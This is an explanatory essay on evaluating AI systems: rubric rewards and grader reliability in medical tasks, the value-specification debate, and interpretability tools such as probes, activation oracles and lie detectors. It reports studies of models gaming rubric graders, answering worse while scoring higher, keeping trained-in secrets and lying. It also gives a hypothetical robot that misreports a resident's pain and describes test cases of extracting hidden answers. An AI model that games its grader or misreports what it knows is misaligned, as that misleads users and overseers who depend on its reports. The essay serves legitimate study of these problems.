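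A model given a principle such as "be kind" has to work out what kindness requires in each case. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, tested how much this matters by training one model on a short list of generic criteria, such as whether the response was concise, and others on criteria written for each question. The generic list worked less well. They think it missed what particular questions required and the common mistakes in answering them.

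General principles may still help if a model first applies them to the specific case. *ClinAlign* (2026) extracted general health principles and used them to build a rubric for each medical question. Models trained with these rubrics did as well as models trained on the same 7,034 questions with physicians' rubrics, and sometimes slightly better.

*When Rubrics Fail* (2026) found that specific criteria help a grader by giving it concrete facts to check, but can't cover every error a doctor would care about. Generic criteria cover more of those errors but depend more on the grader's knowledge.

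### Rubrics as rewards

Gunjal and colleagues used a language model to write rubrics for about 20,000 medical questions and 20,000 science questions. For each question, the model turned a reference answer into a list of criteria, 7.5 on average, and labelled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. The researchers gave these labels weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9.

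The agent was Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model. It wrote 16 answers to each question, and a second model, GPT-4o-mini, graded them. Write cⱼ = 1 if an answer meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't, and wⱼ for the criterion's weight. The reward is then

(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …).

In an alternative version, the grader reads the whole rubric and gives the answer a single rating from 1 to 10. This generally worked better than adding up the weights.

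One experiment compared ways of training on medical conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark OpenAI released in 2025. In this experiment, the rubric methods used the single rating.

| How the grader rated answers in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Overall impression | 23.9% |
| Comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric by physicians | 34.8% |
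| Rubric by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

The rubrics worked clearly better than grading by overall impression, but much of the benefit seems to come from the reference answers. The exact weights mattered little. In a separate test, a model trained on rubrics without importance labels scored 38.8%, and one trained on rubrics with the labels scored 37.2%.

For the main medical results, GPT-4o-mini graded the answers both in training and in the final evaluation, so some of the gain may come from learning to write answers that GPT-4o-mini scores highly. The science models also improved on multiple-choice questions, with a relative gain of up to 7% over training on an overall impression of each answer. That gain is harder to attribute to the grader, because those questions have fixed answers.

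### Two explanations of an aching hip

Suppose an X-ray shows that the care robot's resident has osteoarthritis, and her daughter asks a language model to "explain this diagnosis kindly and accurately". A designer might turn the request into five criteria, using Gunjal and colleagues' weights.

Answer A begins with sympathy for her pain, then spends two pages explaining the worn cartilage, exercise, painkillers and surgery, including the death rate for each kind of operation. It ends by inviting questions, and everything in it is true.

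Answer B is short: "I'm sorry your hip has been keeping you awake. The cartilage that cushions the joint has worn thin. That's common at your age, and there are good ways to ease the pain. Let's start with the nights."

| Criterion | Weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains that the cartilage has worn | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Avoids false statements | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
| Mentions exercise, painkillers and surgery | 0.7 | Yes | No |
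| Expresses sympathy | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Invites questions | 0.3 | Yes | No |
| **Total** | **3.6** | **3.6 (100%)** | **2.6 (72%)** |

Answer A frightens the resident, and she stops reading halfway through. Answer B reassures her and leaves her ready to talk about treatment. She prefers B, although it scores 28 points lower on the rubric. The grader has made no mistakes, because A meets every criterion. The rubric gives credit for a sympathetic sentence, but an answer's kindness also depends on what it leaves out.

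The designer could add a pitfall criterion, "avoids frightening her needlessly", with a weight of 0.9. Answer A then scores 3.6/4.5, or 80%, and B scores 3.5/4.5, or 78%, so A still wins. For B to win, the new criterion would need a weight above 1.0, which is more than an essential criterion gets. A retired nurse with the same hip problem might prefer A, and then ranking B first would be wrong for her.

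### How often graders and physicians agree

HealthBench contains 5,000 conversations about health. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians across 60 countries. They wrote about 48,000 criteria, and a language model checks whether each answer meets them.

OpenAI also had physicians apply some of the criteria, to compare their verdicts with the model's. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these verdicts on 29,511 cases, where a case is one answer judged by one criterion. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. They marked the criterion as met 77% of the time, and two people marking criteria as met at random at that rate would disagree about 35% of the time. The physicians therefore agreed more often than they would by chance, but by a smaller margin than their 77.5%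 agreement rate alone suggests.

OpenAI reports a macro-F1 of 0.709 for its grader, GPT-4.1. This measure gives "met" and "not met" equal importance, so a grader can't do well by passing nearly everything. One that always said "met" would match 77% of the physicians' verdicts but have a macro-F1 of only about 0.44. Agreement between the model and physicians ranged from 55% to 75%, the same range as between physicians. (OpenAI presumably calculated this range with a stricter measure than simple matching, given the 77.5%.)

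Borgohain and Mariathas attribute only 2.4% of the variation in physicians' verdicts to differences between physicians, such as some being stricter than others. They attribute 15.8% to the criterion being applied and the remaining 81.8% to the particular case and noise. Missing context or ambiguous wording in the conversation more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. Clearer conversations might therefore reduce disagreement a little, though missing context and ambiguous wording explained only about 3% of the variation.

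Newer graders do somewhat better in other tests. In one by Mahmoud and colleagues, three leading models had macro-F1 scores of 79.4 to 81.3 out of 100 when compared with medical and science experts. But graders can disagree even when a criterion is explicit. In an example from *Judging the Judges* (2026), the rubric required the answer to say that nobody should override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow. The answer said that overriding it could be justified, but the model judges disagreed about how severely to mark it down.

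A model may therefore grade ordinary answers about as reliably as a second physician. Training is a harder test because it rewards the agent for finding answers that the grader overrates, as also happens with an evaluation simulator.

### Rising rubric scores and worse answers

Mahmoud and colleagues separated two ways this can go wrong. In the first, the grader misapplies the rubric. They trained the same small model with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and with a stronger one. Every 25 training steps, a panel of three leading models checked the criteria that the grader had marked as newly satisfied. On medical questions, the share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% with the weak grader but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one.

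The two graders made the same kinds of mistake. They often accepted an answer that met only one of a criterion's two requirements. They also sometimes gave credit for a claim that the answer only implied, or accepted an answer that was on the right topic but missed the exact point.

In the second case, the grader applies the rubric correctly but the rubric leaves something out, as with the two explanations of the hip. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical model's answers before and after training with the strong grader. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when judging by the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when judging without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored about 1 point higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for accuracy and 2.9 lower for conciseness. The rubrics gave about 90% of their weight to things an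 answer should contain and only about 9% to errors or faults it should avoid.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a larger reversal on HealthBench. Training on medical rubrics raised a small model's score on the benchmark's detailed rubrics from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on a separate set of physician-written criteria for whether the answer makes the right decision for the particular user fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, including one against burying the referral in a long answer.

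The researchers blame the weighted sum, which lets an answer make up for a missed decision by including easy items. They tested this by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming one more relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as rewording an answer changed it.

To fix this, they sort the criteria into a few groups and give credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it. Each group also lists a failure, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the credit. This raised the score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 36.8 without reducing the rubric score, although the untrained model still scored much higher, at 54.1.

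Grouping can also give good answers low scores. Suppose the designer divides the six hip criteria into an accuracy group and a kindness group. Answer A passes the accuracy group and scores 58%. Answer B fails the accuracy group because it lists no treatments and the kindness group because it doesn't invite questions, so it scores 0. All-or-nothing groups work only if every criterion in a group is necessary.

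In both studies, language models graded the final answers, even where physicians had written the criteria. The studies therefore show that a rubric score can rise while other reasonable measures fall, but they are not direct evidence of what physicians would think. *ResidencyRL* (2026) does provide such evidence, and its clinicians' preferences matched the rubric scores. Training Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash in simulated consultations raised its average rubric score from 3.93 to 4.43. Clinicians who compared the two versions without knowing which was which preferred the trained one in 87.6% of 97 cases. The model and the training both differed greatly from those in the other studies, so it is hard to say why the results differed.

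The damage may also depend on the subject. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, judges without a rubric nearly always preferred the trained model's creative and practical writing, and usually preferred its general conversation. In science, one judge almost always preferred the trained model and the other usually preferred the untrained one.

Experts' preferences are also an imperfect standard. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) analysed 5,146 comparisons by clinicians. Length, clarity and completeness accounted for 51.7% of the explained variation in their preferences, and accuracy and harmlessness accounted for the other 48.3%. Clinicians can therefore prefer an answer because it is long and fluent, just as such an answer can score well on a rubric.

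### Barnett's argument about specifying values

These experiments are relevant to an older dispute about whether language models have made human values easy to specify. Yudkowsky once illustrated the difficulty with the example of a person who asks a genie to get their mother out of a burning building. A genie that takes the wish literally might throw her out. The person also cares about her health and much else, and would have to include all of it in the wish.

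Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that GPT-4 had weakened this claim. Yudkowsky and his colleagues Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had presented two tasks as hard: specifying a function that rates how good any outcome is about as well as an ordinary person could, and getting an AI to pursue the outcomes that the function rates highly. Barnett thought GPT-4 was well on the way to completing the first task, because people could ask it whether an outcome was good and usually get a reasonable answer. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values.

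He also distinguished such a function from merely understanding people's values. An AI might understand those values perfectly and still lie about them or say nothing, whereas GPT-4 gives its verdicts in plain text that people can read and use.

According to Barnett's summary, which he admits is rough, Yudkowsky and Bensinger reply that he has misread the old argument. They say the problem was always to make an AI care about human values, and they never doubted that a capable AI would understand them. The title of a Bensinger essay says that the genie "knows but doesn't care". Richard made a similar distinction in his exchange with Wentworth about the pointers problem.

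Barnett answers by citing the group's own writings. In 2016, Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". A year later, he compared AI to Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which floods the room because its instructions left out other things Mickey cared about. Barnett reads Bensinger's essay as a warning about an AI that pursues a badly written function too faithfully, rather than one that ignores a good function. These passages support Barnett's view that the group once considered both tasks hard, although he chose them himself. He adds that the group's current arguments matter much more than its views from ten years ago.

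### Understanding a word, scoring by it and acting on it

Recent evidence supports Barnett much more strongly on whether models understand terms such as "accurate" or "kind". Graders agree with physicians about as often as physicians agree with each other. In Mahmoud and colleagues' study, even the untrained medical model met 75% of the rubric by weight when it received the criteria as instructions. Without the criteria, neither it nor any trained version came close. The model could follow the criteria when they were stated, but it couldn't reliably infer them from the question alone.

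Using a model's verdicts as an objective is harder. Barnett asked only that the function match an ordinary person's judgment, the standard he thought Yudkowsky's essay implied. One objection is that the more powerfully a system optimises a function, the more exact the function has to be. The medical experiments give this some support, even with small models. Graders that were reliable on ordinary answers became less reliable once an agent had trained against them, and better graders didn't make up for an incomplete rubric. A human grader might do no better, given what clinicians' preferences depend on. So a function can meet Barnett's standard and still be unsafe to maximise.

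The evidence on whether models do what users mean is mixed. Barnett pointed out that GPT-4 generally did what he meant, and the clinicians who preferred the trained Gemini model were also judging its behaviour. However, the o3 model in Højmark and colleagues' experiment understood its promise to be honest, but whether it kept the promise depended heavily on what it believed its grader rewarded. GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden answers in METR's tests of its programming. Both cases fit the reply that Barnett attributes to Yudkowsky and Bensinger, but they come from tests designed to reveal misbehaviour or prone to encourage it, so they don't show how often models ignore what users mean.

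Stating the objective in ordinary language doesn't close the sensing gap either. A language model that reads the care robot's log could judge whether the resident is comfortable instead of scoring temperature and noise, and it might take into account things the designer's formula ignores, such as the resident cutting a visit short. But it still couldn't distinguish silent pain from a nap, because both would leave the same log.

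## Reading the agent's representations and teaching its concepts to people

Suppose the care robot's better microphone picks up the resident's sighs, and its network registers that she is in pain, but it reports "comfortable" to her daughter. More feedback on the reports may not fix this, because Friedl and colleagues proved that training based only on an agent's behaviour cannot guarantee honesty. An engineer could instead try to read from the network whether she is in pain.

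### How a probe works

A neural network processes its input in layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that an engineer trains on those numbers, leaving the network unchanged. Write h for the activations at one layer. A linear probe computes

p = σ(w·h + b),

where w·h multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. For a pain probe, the engineer could record activations on afternoons when a nurse knows how the resident feels, then adjust w and b until p is high when she is in pain and low when she isn't.

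An even simpler method sets w to the difference between the average activations in the two groups. If a layer had only two activations, with averages of (3, 1) during pain and (1, 1) otherwise, w would be (2, 0), and the second activation would not affect the probe's output.

A probe might reveal a belief that is missing from the output, because training can make a model's output differ from its beliefs. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) point out in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* that representing what is true helps a model with many tasks. The same model may still output falsehoods, because it imitates people's misconceptions or because raters reward answers that only look right. If it computes what is true in one layer and what to say in a later one, a probe on the earlier layer could detect the truth.

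A probe cannot close the sensing gap, because identical sensor readings produce identical activations.

### Contrast-consistent search

Nobody can label examples for questions that nobody can answer, so Burns and colleagues looked for a way to train a probe without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, takes a yes-no question such as "Are cats mammals?" and makes two statements from it, one answering yes and the other no. The probe assigns them probabilities of being true, p⁺ and p⁻. Training minimises the average over all questions of

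[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is small when at least one of them is close to 0.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | First term | Second term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With only the first term, a probe could output 0.5 for every statement, and with only the second it could output 0. To keep the probe from simply detecting which statement ends in "yes", the method first subtracts the average activations of the "yes" statements from each "yes" statement's activations, and does the same for the "no" statements.

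Across five models and ten sets of questions, these probes were right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers, corrected for any lean towards one answer, were right 67.2% of the time, and probes trained with labels 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting each prompt with wrongly answered questions. Most models' accuracy held up, but UnifiedQA's fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The probe's accuracy on that model went from 82.1% to 83.8%.

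The weakness is that other properties besides truth also flip between a statement and its negation, including "what most people would say is true" and the verdict of an evaluation simulator. A probe that tracked either one perfectly would have a loss of 0. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes a related problem. Subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the statements in a pair, and the method then assumes that the next most prominent difference is knowledge, but it may not be. The loss also doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true". In their tests, Burns and colleagues took whichever reading was more accurate, which still requires some correct answers.

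Levinstein and Herrmann made their opinion of such methods clear in the title of a paper, "Still no lie detector for language models".

### Alice, Bob and the quirky models

Testing whether a probe tracks the truth or the model's output requires models that give false answers while still representing the true ones internally. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) made 96 such models by training eight models on each of 12 sets of questions. Each model learned to answer correctly when "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic mistakes when "Bob" did. In addition problems, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

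The hardest test was to train probes on Alice's easy questions and apply them to Bob's hard ones. An evaluator is in a similar position, since she can label only easy cases in which she trusts the model. The score is the chance that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Probe | Score |
|---|---|
| Trained to reproduce Bob's answers | 0.53 |
| Best probe trained on Alice's easy questions | 0.79 |
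| Trained on the truth in Alice's prompts | 0.87 |

The best probe therefore closed (0.79 − 0.53) / (0.87 − 0.53), or about three-quarters, of the gap. When the test questions were no harder than the training questions, it closed 89%. Contrast-consistent search closed 54% of the gap in the hard test. Its supposed advantage was that it could use questions nobody could label, but when it trained on all the questions, including those, it closed only 15%.

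On Alice's prompts, the true answer and the model's answer are always the same, so a probe trained on them could learn to predict either one. Probes in the middle layers mostly learned to predict the true answer, but those in later layers sometimes learned to predict the model's answer. Mallen and colleagues therefore suggest using the earliest layer at which a probe does nearly as well on its training task as the best probe at any layer.

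They also tried an alarm that learns what the probes' outputs normally look like on Alice's easy questions and flags anything unusual. With the best probes, it scored 0.95 at telling Bob's hard questions from Alice's. The alarm doesn't identify the true answer, but an evaluator could use it to decide which reports to investigate.

These results are encouraging, but Bob's lies are easy to detect because his mistakes follow a short rule and the models had presumably learned most of the facts before they were trained to answer as Bob.

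### Lie detectors on harder cases

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested four lie detectors, two of them probes. Cooney first asked 31 models, with up to a trillion parameters, to lie, and all four detectors worked better on the more capable models. He then tried the detectors on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs, which he had verified by reading the models' written reasoning. Both probes did much worse. Only another language model that read the reasoning still did well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because Cooney had chosen beliefs that showed up in the reasoning. He concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

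Role-play causes a different problem, because a model playing a conspiracy theorist says false things that are true according to the character. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 such responses from three models and tested eight existing probes on them. Many of the probes failed, especially at separating correct from incorrect answers given by the same character. A model may not be lying when it says something false in character, but an evaluator who wants to know whether the statement is true needs a probe that isn't affected by the role.

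### Activation oracles

A probe answers one fixed question. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer any question about another model's activations. Their oracle starts as a copy of the model under study. Its prompt contains a question in English and some placeholder symbols, and the researchers add a recorded activation v to the oracle's own activation h at each placeholder:

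h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖.

The double bars stand for length, so the added part is always as long as the activation already there.

The training set had about a million examples of three kinds. Some were questions about the instructions the model was following, such as what tone it was using. Others were yes-no questions about a text, such as whether a review was positive. In the rest, the oracle had to predict the words just before or after the ones that produced the activations, a task that needs no human labels.

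The researchers then tested the oracles on models with secrets. One group of models had learned to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method for reading a model's internals. Another model followed hidden instructions that it received in code, and on that task the oracle scored 59% and the earlier method 52%. The oracles achieved these results without having seen activations from models with secrets in training. On one of the three secret-keeping tasks, a method that used only the model's text did better than the oracle.

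An oracle could also succeed just by reconstructing the text that the model was reading and answering from that, as anyone with the text could. To rule out this possibility, called text inversion, Karvonen and colleagues trained models on facts about 100 fictional people and gave them prompts containing only a name. When asked for the person's favourite food or sport, the oracles for open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for an untrained copy, and the one for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time. The models themselves could answer such questions more than 80% of the time. So the oracles recovered some facts that weren't in the prompt, but missed most of those the models could give.

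They also guess when they have little to go on, having never been trained to express doubt. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce this guessing and another common fault, answers too vague to be wrong. They blamed vagueness partly on the training questions, many of which probably couldn't be answered from the activations. To replace those questions, they had a language model split a piece of written reasoning in two and ask about the second half. The model chose questions that would be hard to answer from the text of the first half but might be answerable from the activations.

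With this and other changes, the score on their new benchmark rose from 0.24 to 0.44, where 0 is chance. Bauer and colleagues still call the gain in capability marginal and say the oracles often hallucinate. In many cases, an engineer could learn just as much by reading the model's written reasoning.

Their most practical suggestion is to ask several times. On the secret-word task, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. At least eight of ten answers agreed for only 19.4% of the items, but for those items the agreed answer was right 94.3% of the time.

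### Concepts a model is ready to put into words

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, July 2026) presents the Jacobian lens, a tool for finding concepts that a model is "poised to verbalize" (MindBlog, *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, 2026). It measures each activation's average effect on the model's later output across many contexts. Engineers can use it without first labeling examples of each concept.

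Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) calls the concepts found inside Claude the J-space and reports that Claude uses them flexibly. Once "France" is active there, for example, Claude can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers blocked the J-space, Claude still chatted normally but lost its more demanding reasoning abilities. The paper compares the J-space to the small part of a person's brain activity that the person can describe and use deliberately.

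Most of the attention has gone to the comparison with consciousness, which Dehaene and Naccache (2026) discuss at length in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*. The researchers revised their paper in response to the pair's questions while it was still in draft. For an evaluator, it matters more that outsiders can use the method. Hugging Face's *J-Space* repeats a small example on an open model.

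The lens seems well suited to cases where a model represents one answer and outputs another. It is less suited to information that the model uses without being ready to put it into words, and the researchers say most of the processing is of this kind. Suppose the care robot's network adjusts the heating when it registers pain, much as a person shifts in a chair without thinking. The lens might then show nothing about pain, although an ordinary probe might detect it.

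### Checking a reading when nobody knows the answer

Most of these tests avoided the problem by setting up cases where the answer was already known. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses transcripts in which a reply counts as a lie if someone told the model to deceive and the model gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise gets right. The audit also tests each probe on kinds of lie that were missing from the probe's training. This is a sensible precaution, but people still have to think of the lies and stage them. Cooney's probes worked on lies that models told on request but much less well on beliefs instilled by training, so success on staged lies may be weak evidence that a probe will detect the lies that matter.

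Another check is to interfere with the network. If an engineer suppresses the supposed pain signal and the robot stops fetching the hot-water bottle, the robot was evidently using that signal. But the robot would also stop if the signal meant "the nurse will think she is in pain" and it had learned to please the nurse.

Consistency is even weaker evidence. Asking an oracle the same question ten times exposes random guesses, but an oracle that reliably misreads an activation will give the same wrong answer every time. Christiano and colleagues made a similar point about their reporter, which could give whatever answers would pass people's checks.

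Mallen and colleagues set a more modest and perhaps the most useful goal, which is a reading that makes different mistakes from the evaluator, even if it is no more accurate. Suppose the daughter misjudges her mother's afternoons 30% of the time, and so does the probe. If their errors are independent, both are right on 49% of afternoons and both are wrong on 9%, so when they agree they are right 49/58 of the time, or 84%. If the probe has instead learned to predict what the daughter will think, they always agree and are right only 70% of the time. She could find out which case she is in by paying a nurse to sit with her mother on a random sample of afternoons, at least for the kinds of pain a nurse can detect.

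### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

All these methods express what the agent knows in words people already have. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried instead to add to what people know. AlphaZero is a program that learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and plays better than any person.

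Schut and colleagues represent a concept as a direction v in the network's activations. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations, so they compared the line it preferred with worse ones it had considered. They looked for the simplest v, meaning the one whose entries have the smallest total size, that satisfies

v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ is the network's activations along the preferred line and z⁻ its activations along a worse one. (For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed.) No human labels are involved.

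This produced many candidates, some of which were old ideas or applied to only one position. To filter them, the researchers trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrate a concept. They kept the concept only if the weaker version hadn't already learned it and, after training, improved on new positions of the same kind. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. They dropped 27.1% of the rest because their directions could be rebuilt about as well from human games as from AlphaZero's.

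Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then each tried to solve a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

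In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, which tempted Black to push a pawn, and then retreated it to the natural square. The seemingly harmless pawn move weakens Black's king just enough for White to sacrifice the queen later and come out ahead. The grandmaster called a related idea "not natural". He solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before the lesson and two of four after it.

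The improvement is promising, but the study was small. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because any whole-number gains that fit those counts and that average would give at least 0.32. The grandmasters may also have learned only to look for strange moves. The researchers checked for something similar with the weaker AlphaZero, which improved much less when they trained it on random positions. They didn't run this comparison with the grandmasters, though they argue that players this strong look for unobvious moves anyway.

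A solution counts as "correct" here if it matches AlphaZero's move, which is a reasonable standard in chess because AlphaZero's results show how strong it is. But if the care robot taught the daughter to judge comfort the way it does, she would agree with it more whether or not it was right.

### New words for machine concepts

The grandmasters learned concepts they had no names for. Schut and colleagues, who struggled to describe these concepts, suggest that a truly new concept may need a new term. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposes more generally that people and machines share new words, some for human concepts that machines should learn precisely and others for machine concepts that people lack. A good word would be general enough to reuse and specific enough to be informative.

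They demonstrated the idea with one word that controls the length of a language model's responses and another that makes its responses more varied. Both are useful, but they teach the machine concepts that people already understand. An evaluator needs words that teach people the machine's concepts. The care robot might have learned to detect a particular kind of quiet that comes before a bad night. If the daughter had a word for it, she could ask about it and put it in the robot's instructions. She would still have to learn to use the word correctly, perhaps from examples, as the grandmasters did.

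### What people can label and what they can learn

Probes trained on human labels find only concepts that somebody has already thought of. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that probes could recover many human chess concepts from the network, although it had never seen a human game. That is encouraging for translation, but those probes could not have found the bishop manoeuvre, because nobody had a label for it. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) found a "shortcut" direction that tracked cheating by small models on programming tasks, but they first had to think of shortcuts and construct 80 pairs of sentences to illustrate them.

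Oracles and the Jacobian lens need fewer labels, but they still answer in words that a language model already has. Schut and colleagues' search doesn't depend on labels or words, but the concepts it finds are useful only to evaluators who can learn them. The researchers kept only concepts that a weaker program could learn from examples, and some of the best chess players in the world still missed more than half of the new puzzles.

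How much this matters depends on how many of an agent's important concepts are unfamiliar to people. There is evidence that trained models converge on similar representations, so the broad categories may be familiar, but this evidence is weakest for fine detail. Pain is a familiar concept, so the daughter needs a probe for silent pain rather than a new word. To train the probe, somebody has to know which quiet afternoons were painful, and her mother could tell them if she were willing.
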